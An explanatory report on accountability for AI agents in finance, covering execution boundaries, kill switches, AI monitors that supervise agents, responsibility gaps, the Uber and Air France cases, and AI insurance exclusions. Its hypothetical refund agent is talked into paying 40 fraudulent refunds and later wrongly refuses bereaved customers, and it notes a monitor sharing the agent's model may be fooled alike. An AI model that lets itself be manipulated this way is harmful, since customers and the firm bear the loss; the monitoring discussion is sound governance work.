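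Firms can contain some of this unpredictability with what the consortium calls execution boundaries, which separate a model's reasoning from the actions a system takes. The refund agent's rule checks already work this way. Such a boundary also helps with the requirement for exclusive control, because a bank that rents its model from a supplier can still write and own the code at the boundary. If the bank relied instead on safeguards inside the supplier's product, it would struggle to meet a rule like 15c3-5. Few firms know such products well. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built, and only 24% for systems from third parties.

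Stopping a system can also do damage. The consortium's February minutes give the example of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. An agent acts too fast for people to debate which harm is worse at the time, so someone has to decide beforehand. The answer will be different for a refund agent than for a payments network.

Every firm could also set sensible limits and still contribute to a crash. Breeden worries that trading agents may respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a fall in prices steeper. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) describes a simulation from the Wharton School, a US business school, in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to each other. A manager at a single firm cannot see that happening or set a cap that prevents it.

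Limits of that kind have to come from outside the firm. Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers, to restrict or halt trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the blog for Bank of England staff, suggested capping how much money an agent-controlled account can move and, as a last resort, cutting an agent off from payment networks. Under either proposal, public officials would choose some of the limits and have to answer for them.

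### Software that supervises agents

Fixed limits let the 40 fraudulent refunds through because each payment was small and the fees were real. One response is to have a second AI system monitor the first. The monitor reads the customer's message, the account history and the agent's proposed payment, and scores how suspicious the case looks. It lets cases below a threshold go ahead and either blocks the rest or holds them for a person. Unlike a clerk who reads a sample, the monitor can read all 10,000 requests and compare each with the others, so it might detect that 40 customers had told much the same story.

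Supporters want to apply the idea widely. One consortium member said in February that errors may become so hard to spot in a system's outputs that firms will have to monitor its individual components in real time. Regulators are considering similar tools. The FCA's *Mills Review* calls for an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the regulator would use AI tools to detect risks emerging across the financial system. The Paypers reports that the FCA is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets.

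The usual reply is that someone must still decide whether to trust the monitor and what threshold to set. Suppose that 100 of the month's 10,000 refund requests are fraudulent. At a strict threshold, the monitor catches 90 of them but also holds up 495 honest customers, and clerks need about 29 hours to review the 585 cases. At a looser threshold, it catches 60 and holds up only 50 honest customers, and the clerks need under six hours.

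| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests caught | 90 | 60 |
| Fraudulent requests paid | 10 | 40 |
| Honest customers delayed | 495 | 50 |
| Clerks' time | 29 hours | 5.5 hours |

The strict threshold saves the bank £1,800 in fraud but costs about £480 more in clerks' time, at £20 an hour. The bank is roughly £1,320 better off and another 445 honest customers have to wait, so it gains about £3 for each of them. If the bank thinks sparing an honest customer the delay is worth more than that, it should choose the looser threshold. As with the daily cap, a person has to put a value on the wait, however accurate the monitor becomes.

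Trusting the monitor is a separate decision from setting its threshold. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, a story that fools one may well fool the other. The bank could use a different supplier's model, or slip invented frauds into the queue each week and count how many the monitor catches. It could add a second monitor to watch the first, but then it would have to decide whether to trust the second. Eventually a person has to look at the test results and accept the misses that remain.

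Supporters of automated supervision can accept all of this, including that somebody should answer for the monitor. The disagreement is over how much that person still has to do. An executive at Basware, which sells invoice-processing software, argues in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that agents should earn authority one task at a time. An agent starts by making recommendations, then acts within agreed thresholds while a person reviews the exceptions, and works independently only within limits the firm has tested. It can also lose that authority. The manager therefore has to keep judging whether the agent's record justifies a higher limit, and notice when it no longer does.

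In October 2026 the FCA and three other UK regulators said in a joint statement on personal AI agents that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. A firm that lets software make decisions therefore remains fully responsible, but the statement doesn't determine which person inside the firm answers for the threshold.

### How much firms delegate now

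The best UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its October survey with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, only the 105 that completed the full version answered the detailed questions about agents. The survey found that 80% of firms had deployed agents, and it gives a figure of 2% for broad autonomy, meaning that the agents could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

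The figures between those two are more useful here. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 46% of firms, or about 48, had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, which is roughly the arrangement that supporters of automated safeguards recommend. Quoting only the 2% would leave out this more common arrangement. The paper also reports that 22% of firms had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Firms could report more than one type, so the percentages overlap.

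The agents mostly do low-risk work. Office productivity and coding were the most common uses, and 16% of firms had agents that communicated with customers automatically. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to do so in the coming year. The hypothetical bank's refund agent does two of those three things, which makes the bank bolder than most firms. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that the large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades either.

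The survey relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole sector. Comparisons with the 2024 survey are unreliable because both the respondents and the questions changed. A single extra firm would have raised the 2% to 3%. The percentages count firms, not decisions, so a large bank with hundreds of agents counts the same as a small insurer with one. That could matter a lot because, according to Lewis Silkin, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported.

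Firms that let agents act within limits need to know whether the limits are working. In the survey of 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. A separate survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) summarises, found that 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, and that 42% had no defined kill switch for a model that crossed its preset boundaries. Two of the survey's backers, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI software to banks, and SAS especially gains if banks feel behind on governance. Even if the true figure is half of that 42%, about one bank in five has set boundaries for its models without deciding how to shut down a model that crosses them.

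## The case against naming people who lack control

A manager can defend the limits on an AI agent only if she had the power to change them and enough information to know when she should. Critics of named accountability think managers often have neither the power nor the information.

Suppose the refund bank's operations department signed a contract that lets the AI supplier update the model without notice. After an update in June, the agent starts refusing refunds to recently bereaved customers, whom the bank intends to treat generously. It refuses about ten a day for three weeks, a total of 210 people and £12,600. No alert fires, because the monitoring covers only payments. The head of customer service did not know about the update, could not have delayed it and had no figures on refusals. When a newspaper runs the story, the bank announces that she was accountable for refunds and has left.

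This seems unfair to her, but the critics' stronger argument is about safety. Her departure changes neither the contract nor the monitoring, and her successor takes over the same agent, which the supplier can still change overnight. Her departure also gives the bank a reason to stop investigating, since the bank appears to have found the cause. On this view, naming someone without real power can be worse than naming nobody, because people would at least keep asking questions about an unexplained failure.

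### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that the driver does not take the full force. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. Unlike the car part, it protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

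One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane lost the protections that normally prevent a stall. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At extreme angles the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so the alarm came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

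French investigators cited the feedback from the plane's systems, the pilots' training and the crew's response, but American news reports led with the pilots. Elish traces this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, so the failure could only be the pilots'. This is why Elish considers a crumple zone more than a scapegoat. The official definition of a failure already excludes the machine, so the blame falls on a person without anyone having to look for one.

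Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians quickly typed an incorrect series of commands. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish expects crumple zones mainly right after well-publicised accidents. The argument is based on a handful of famous cases and is more about public perceptions of blame than legal liability, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

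Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to current AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. The nurse, whose job has become catching the chatbot's mistakes, gets the blame, while the provider disclaims responsibility for the consequences. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is about people working with drone swarms in emergencies, describes an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category he had no means to check.

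If the refund agent ran at level 4, the likely crumple zone would be a clerk with 15 seconds to approve each payment and no access to the account history. At level 5 there is no clerk, so the nearest person is the head of customer service.

People don't always blame only the nearest human, though. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios in which an AI system contributed to harm. When a scenario also included a developer, participants rated the human user as less responsible and held the developer responsible too. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. This suggests that blame depends heavily on who appears in the story, which fits Elish's emphasis on news coverage. Publishing who built and configured the system may therefore be an easy partial remedy.

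### Four responsibility gaps

A crumple zone forms where responsibility is otherwise missing. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for AI in 2004. He argued that people can be blamed only for what they could predict and control, and that machines that learn make both difficult. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and point out that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before AI.

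| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm | The supplier's engineer did not know the bank's bereavement policy, and the bank did not know about the update |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A complaints handler cannot tell a widow why the agent refused her |
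| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A council uses the same agent to refund parking fines, and the supplier keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The team that built the monitoring thought only about money leaving the bank |

Naming the head of customer service does little about most of these gaps. She can apologise to the widow, but she can't explain the refusal if nobody recorded the reason for it. If nobody deserved blame, blaming her fills the culpability gap with the wrong person. But naming her could help with active responsibility, because a manager who learns before launch that she will answer for refusals has a reason to ask for figures on them. This is the strongest argument for named accountability, provided that somebody has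 to give her the figures when she asks.

Some philosophers doubt that the gaps matter much. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they reply that reasonable care is much less settled for AI than for bridges, and that leaving engineers to define it would let the profession judge itself. The managers who wanted the FCA to tell them how much checking is enough also lacked a settled standard of reasonable care.

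*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The bereavement refusals look like a control misalignment, because anyone can find out who answers for refunds, but someone else controlled what went wrong.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to close the gaps by designing for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. The version they use, which Santoni de Sio developed with van den Hoven in 2018, requires a system to meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

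Tracking requires the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures to respond to the relevant people's reasons and to the relevant facts. The bank has reasons to be generous to bereaved customers, but after the June update the agent turns them away, so tracking fails even though every payment control works. If a clerk read the refusals every morning and reversed the bad ones, the arrangement as a whole would respond to the bank's reasons again, even if the model didn't understand bereavement.

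Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system meets two tests. She must know enough about what the system can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and be capable of fulfilling that role. The supplier's engineer knows how the update changed the model but doesn't expect to answer to the bank's customers, while the head of customer service does but has never heard of the update. Neither meets both tests, so tracing fails even though the bank's documents clearly name the head of customer service.

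Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A driverless car in its own lane, with readable signs and predictable traffic, could meet both without supervision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* likewise calls for human control over a drone mission's purpose, operating boundaries and morally significant classifications, but not over every movement. A level 5 refund agent could therefore meet both conditions, and people who favour automated safeguards within human limits can accept them.

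Tracking and tracing are hard to test, however. The bank's wish to save money also counts as a reason, and the theory doesn't settle how much weight it should get against a customer's claim. It also doesn't specify how much the head of customer service must know about the model. Tracking and tracing work better as questions to ask before launch than as a standard a regulator could enforce.

### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

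On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. Within days, as Elish recounts, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company in 2019, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

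The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, found fault with both. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. She was watching a video on it, according to Fortune (2019). The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact.

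Their findings on Uber were also severe. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive reports that it kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "other" because Uber had not programmed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, too short a distance to stop in.

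Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, Streetsblog USA reports, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. The team running the tests had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. Uber rarely used the cameras inside the cars to check on its drivers. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers among the crash's contributing factors.

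The case only partly supports the critics, because the driver did have control. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and her only job was to watch over the car. When Elish was writing, it was still unclear whether the driver had been looking at her phone or at the screen for monitoring the car. The better argument is that people at Uber also had control, yet none of them faced charges. They had decided to rely on one person watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and to do without the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

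Uber addressed the cause of the crash even though the driver was blamed. By November 2019 it had changed its software extensively, and it told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Those changes came about ten months before prosecutors charged the driver, so the prosecution neither produced nor prevented them. They followed Uber's own reviews and a public investigation that examined much more than the driver's conduct. Nobody will send independent investigators to a bank over £12,600 of refunds. The bank will probably investigate itself, which gives it more opportunity to stop once it has someone to blame.

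### Giving the named person the controls

One remedy is to give responsibility and control to the same people. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that responsibility must match actual control and authority, and that anyone who signs off on an AI system's work needs the evidence, time and powers to act. Jarmak applies the same principle to coding agents by checking whether the responsible person has the authority, access, tools and time to do the job.

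The head of customer service fails all four checks on the June update. The bank could move the title to the operations chief, who signed the contract and could have insisted on notice of updates. But the operations chief doesn't decide how generously to treat the bereaved. It seems better to leave the title with her and give her what she lacks. She would need:

- authority to delay an update or stop the agent;
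- access to the refusals as well as the payments;
- a set of perhaps 200 old requests with known right answers, 20 of them from bereaved customers, to run on each new version; and
- a day to look at the results before the new version goes live.

That test would probably have revealed the June fault before it affected a single customer.

More explanations from the agent would not be a substitute. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent produces its account of its reasoning after the fact, and that regulators should rely on records that the surrounding systems capture at the time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that even a good explanation creates only an appearance of accountability if nobody can check or contest the decision.

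However, a bank can't bring all the controls in-house. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when products from several suppliers interact. The paper proposes keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible, but also giving developers and integrators duties that reflect their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

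*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* places responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent's operating parameters. Taken literally, that could mean the payments engineer who entered the £30,000 cap on someone else's instructions, which would make her a new crumple zone. The rule makes sense only if "configure" means deciding the limit.

### Making the firm liable

The other remedy is to make the company pay instead of looking for a responsible individual. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after the trip, which the airline did not allow. As Li and colleagues recount, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal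 rejected the argument. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to work out which employee had written, bought or approved the chatbot.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* goes further and proposes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. The firm could then not avoid liability by arguing that its agent had acted unpredictably.

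Data protection regulators already take a similar position. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority defended its risk-scoring system partly by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The regulator replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. Reed and colleagues also find that regulators tend to enforce seemingly absolute duties less strictly against firms that followed their guidance.

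Firms can treat such payments as a cost of doing business. If one in ten of the 210 bereaved customers complains, and the bank pays each of them the £60 plus £100 for distress, it pays £3,360. It keeps the £11,340 it should have refunded to the other 189 and has no financial reason to look for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that liability may be a weak incentive for companies that can easily pay, and suggest that public blame sometimes works better. A regulator could also make the bank find and repay everyone. But compensating only those who complain can do less on its own when the firm is bigger and each loss is smaller.

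Another weakness of relying on the firm's liability is that the firm pays only after the harm. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, considers this liability necessary because the firm decides how much authority to give an agent. But preventing harm again depends on particular people inside the bank, who have to turn that liability into permissions, independent checks and a way to undo mistakes before the agent acts.

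### The manager who chose to deploy

Supporters of named accountability reply more directly that the manager had control when she decided to use the agent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree. If a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do, she is rightly answerable for that decision. Not knowing exactly how the vehicle will fail is no excuse, because she knew she didn't know and went ahead.

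Reed and colleagues point out that people who choose a tool or appoint an agent are not legally responsible for everything that follows. Their responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions they took. The head of customer service could not have foreseen that the June update would affect bereaved customers, but she could easily have foreseen that the supplier would update the model at some point and that an update might change which requests it refused. If she launched the agent without asking about either, she had control and didn't use it. If she asked for notice of updates and the operations department overruled her, or if the board imposed the agent on her, the critics are right about her case.

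But if people answer only for what they know and control, as the critics propose, a manager is safer knowing and controlling less. Reed and colleagues describe the same incentive for firms, which can plead ignorance if they monitor little but produce evidence a regulator can use against them if they monitor thoroughly. A bank that excuses its manager because she had no figures on refusals gives the next manager a reason not to ask for any. Lack of control should therefore excuse a manager only if she tried to gain control or had no realistic way to do so.

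## Why insurers ask who made the decision

Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt compensation even though a chatbot, not an employee, had given him the wrong answer. A company in that position might expect its insurer to reimburse it. Liability insurance pays the compensation a policyholder owes to others, plus its legal costs, but only for the kinds of event the policy describes. Insurers wrote most of those descriptions with people in mind. *From innovation to indemnity*, a note on solicitors' insurance by the law firm Kennedys, reduces the problem to "who caused the error: human or machine?"

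A general liability policy covers injury and damage from an "occurrence", meaning an accident. A professional liability policy, also called professional indemnity or errors and omissions cover, covers mistakes in "professional services". Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers "wrongful acts" by the people who run a company. An AI agent's action may not fit neatly under any of these. National Law Review expects some insurers to argue that relying on an AI's output is not an exercise of professional judgement. They could also argue that harm from a system the company deployed on purpose was no accident. The D&O policy fits best, because a board that fails to oversee its AI has itself done something wrong.

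The refund agent's mistakes would fall under different policies. The insurer Chubb's guide for UK buyers, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, considers a finance tool that pays the wrong beneficiary. Either a crime policy or a professional liability policy might cover the loss. The first dispute would be whether it was fraud or error, since many crime policies exclude pure error. So the bank might have a crime claim for the 40 refunds that fraudsters talked the agent into paying, but not for the 100 duplicate payments after the software update. Both losses are probably too small to claim for, but a larger bank could have the same dispute over millions.

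One commercial property company tried to avoid the problem by asking its insurer to cover an AI agent as a regular member of staff, according to Phil Dawson of Armilla, a specialist AI insurer. Dawson told Newsmax that the company had to buy a special policy instead.

### The medical scribe

An October 2026 article in National Law Review gives the example of an AI scribe, which is software that listens to a medical consultation and writes the notes. The scribe invents a critical detail, and the patient is misdiagnosed and dies.

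If the physician read the note and missed the mistake, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the professional liability policy should pay. A physician who relies on a bad note from a junior colleague makes the same kind of mistake.

Now suppose that no physician read the note. The scribe's text filled in a prescription order by itself, or it triggered an automatic decision about how urgently the emergency department should treat the patient. The invented detail and the patient's injury are the same, but the article leaves open whether the professional liability policy still covers the claim. That depends on the policy's exact wording. The hospital could argue that people made professional decisions when they chose the scribe and connected it to the prescribing system. The insurer could reply that it agreed to cover clinicians' judgement and nobody exercised any.

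The hospital's other policies may not help. Its general liability policy excludes professional services. Its cyber policy is for data breaches and security failures, and nobody hacked the scribe. Cyber wordings vary widely, though, and some might cover this claim. The scribe's supplier probably has insurance for its own errors, but its contract may cap what the hospital can recover.

Insurers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, seem to make the same distinction between human error and technical faults. In their summary of a 2025 report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents those insurers, the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan write that an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to spot a language model's error, but not a fault in the policyholder's own systems or software, which IT or cyber policies would generally cover. If the cyber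 insurer then says that it covers only security failures, a policyholder such as a hospital cannot claim on either policy, despite having paid for both.

Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, compared seven common types of policy with 15 categories of AI risk and found that autonomous actions were among the largest gaps in coverage. Insurers rarely cover such actions unless they are clearly linked to a security failure. The comparison is based on expert judgement rather than claims data.

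A hospital could respond by requiring a physician to click "approve" on every note. A claim would then look more like ordinary malpractice, which helps the hospital, but the approval protects the patient only if the physician reads the notes properly.

### The end of silent cover

Until recently, companies could often rely on silent cover, insurance that pays for AI-related losses only because the policy does not mention AI. Standard policies once covered cyberattacks in the same way, until insurers excluded those losses and sold separate cyber cover.

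In the US, much of the change has come through the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording. This ISO is unrelated to the international standards body. It made three generative AI exclusions available to insurers from January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, explains what coverage each exclusion removes.

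| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, and "completed operations" means work the policyholder has finished. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". That would include the refund agent, because it runs on a language model, but not the ordinary code that checks for duplicates. The forms would make little difference to most of the bank's losses, since general liability insurance doesn't usually cover a £60 shortfall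 in a customer's refund. They would matter if the agent wrote to a customer's employer and called the customer a fraudster.

The words "arising out of" also make the exclusions broader than a business might expect. According to National Law Review, an exclusion may apply even if the AI was not the only cause of the harm, and the dispute is then over whether the AI was closely enough connected to it.

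Berkley, a US insurer, went further with an "absolute" exclusion for its D&O, professional and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the wording, which rules out claims based on any "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". The exclusion applies to all AI, not just generative AI, and "any person or entity" includes suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also excludes claims about the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures.

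That last part should worry anyone whose employer has named them as accountable for an AI system. If customers sued the head of customer service over how she supervised the refund agent, Berkley's wording in the bank's D&O policy would let the insurer refuse to pay her lawyers.

Hamilton Select, another insurer, has a professional liability exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. A hospital with that clause could lose its cover for the scribe's mistake even if a physician had read every word of the note. Under an exclusion this broad, it hardly matters whether a human or a machine made the decision. The distinction matters most in policies that still don't mention AI, or that cover it on conditions.

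It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, with 2,369 in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance and so benefits if contractors worry about gaps in their coverage. It covers regulatory filings rather than policies, and an insurer can file an exclusion without adding it to a customer's policy. One of the people at Verisk who wrote the exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. No leading court case had yet settled how to interpret the exclusions.

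### The argument over broad exclusions

John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). In the same article, Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI is often just a new part of an existing risk, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

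The refund bank shows what Studer means. A clerk there might ask an AI to summarise an account, read the summary, and wrongly refuse a refund. The summary may have misled her, she may have skimmed it, or she may have refused because the refund policy was badly written. The insurer and the bank could spend more on deciding whether the refusal arose out of AI than the claim is worth. Broad wording can also hurt the insurer, because courts usually read an ambiguous clause in the policyholder's favour, and a policyholder can argue that a clause is ambiguous if its definition of AI covers predictive text.

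Marsh arranges insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover wide. Verisk, which sells the exclusions, has the opposite interest. Joe Lam, Verisk's vice president of liability, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. He may well be right, and a company would rather have fire and injury cover that excludes AI than no cover.

Doyle also noted that there had been very few claims so far. This could mean that insurers are excluding a problem they don't have, but it also leaves them with little data for setting a price. A few years with few claims are also poor evidence about losses that might happen all at once.

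### One fault, many claims

Insurance works because most policyholders don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 200 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £2 million a year. If the firms' accidents are unrelated, an insurer with £10 million set aside will run short less than once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that all 200 firms use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update makes it fail everywhere. Claims still average £2 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes £200 million, 20 times what it has. Insurers call this aggregation risk, and charging each firm a fair premium for its own risk doesn't remove it.

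The same thing can happen inside one firm. Chubb warns that a faulty system may repeat a mistake across thousands of transactions before anyone reacts. The firm and its insurer then have to decide whether this counts as one loss or thousands. Most policies have an excess, the amount the policyholder pays first on each claim, and a limit on what the insurer pays per claim. Suppose an investment firm has a policy with an excess of £10,000, a limit of £1 million per claim and no yearly cap. The firm's AI gives 210 customers the same bad advice, costing each £5,000.

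- If these are 210 claims, each is below the excess and the insurer pays nothing.
- If they are one claim of £1.05 million, the insurer pays its £1 million limit.

If ten customers each lost £500,000, the positions would reverse. Ten separate claims would cost the insurer £4.9 million, but a single claim would cost only £1 million. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that the Lloyd's Market Association expects such disputes when an AI tool repeats an error.

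Human review could affect whether the mistake leads to one claim or many. If 210 advisers each missed the model's mistake, someone could argue that there were 210 separate failures, whereas there was more obviously one if the model sent the advice by itself. Much depends on how the policy defines a single claim, but both sides will want to know whether a person looked at each case.

In a survey of 144 people at Lloyd's, most of them underwriters, professional indemnity came out as the type of insurance that AI losses could affect most, according to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*. These are opinions about possible losses, not a record of claims.

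### What specialist insurers examine

Some insurers now sell the cover that others exclude. Since April 2025, Armilla has offered AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's, and in January 2026 it raised its limit to $25 million per company. Before committing to a policy, it tests the customer's AI model for weaknesses and checks whether the customer's risk management follows international standards. One way to show this is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Armilla turns down anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, so the hospital with the automatic scribe might not be able to buy its cover.

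Armilla has also tried to settle in advance which insurer pays. In February 2026 it and the insurer Chaucer launched an arrangement in which Chaucer covers cyber and technology errors, Armilla covers AI liability, and the two divide any loss under agreed rules. That wouldn't settle every dispute, but it should make it harder for either insurer to send the customer to the other.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures companies that build or use AI models. Michael von Gablenz, its head of AI insurance, told Newsmax that no technical method can entirely prevent a model's errors, because models are statistical. So an insurer has to judge how often a model fails and how much each failure costs. Kenneally lists Munich Re among the sellers of performance guarantees, which pay out if an AI system does worse than promised. To price such a guarantee, the insurer needs an agreed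 performance measure and test results to compare it with.

Testudo, a newer specialist, planned to sell cover for generative AI errors without what Big I calls invasive, time-consuming audits. This suits a small firm that uses a bought-in chatbot and can't afford a long inspection. Testudo's co-founder also predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the new ISO exclusions immediately, though Testudo stood to benefit if they did.

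By November 2026, Kenneally was running a company that sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters. Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that specialist policies were usually narrow, with limits that could be low for the risk. Kenneally had also reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). The figure helps Kenneally's business and depends on Kenneally's own coding of each case, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A password check can establish who logged in, but not whether an agent with a valid login made a sensible decision or one within its authority.

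### What underwriters ask

Underwriters have therefore begun to ask about decisions as well as security. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, another large broker, lists questions that customers have already faced in meetings with underwriters in ABA Journal's *Top artificial intelligence insurance tips for lawyers*. They include:

- whether the firm has an AI governance framework with oversight by its board or managers;
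- whether a human has to verify accuracy before the AI takes action; and
- whether the firm logs the AI's actions so that it can review and correct errors.

The question about ownership is easier to find in advice to insurers than on their forms. In February 2026, *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the UK law firm Browne Jacobson, suggested that insurers ask who is responsible for AI outcomes and whether a human always reviews important decisions. It doesn't show how many insurers ask these questions.

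Printed applications can be much cruder. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes one from Philadelphia Indemnity that requires applicants to estimate the share of their revenue from AI software or services and to disclose whether they use generative AI to produce original content, with no meaningful definition of either term. The refund bank could truthfully report no AI revenue and no AI advertising, and the insurer would learn nothing about an agent that pays out £20,000 a day.

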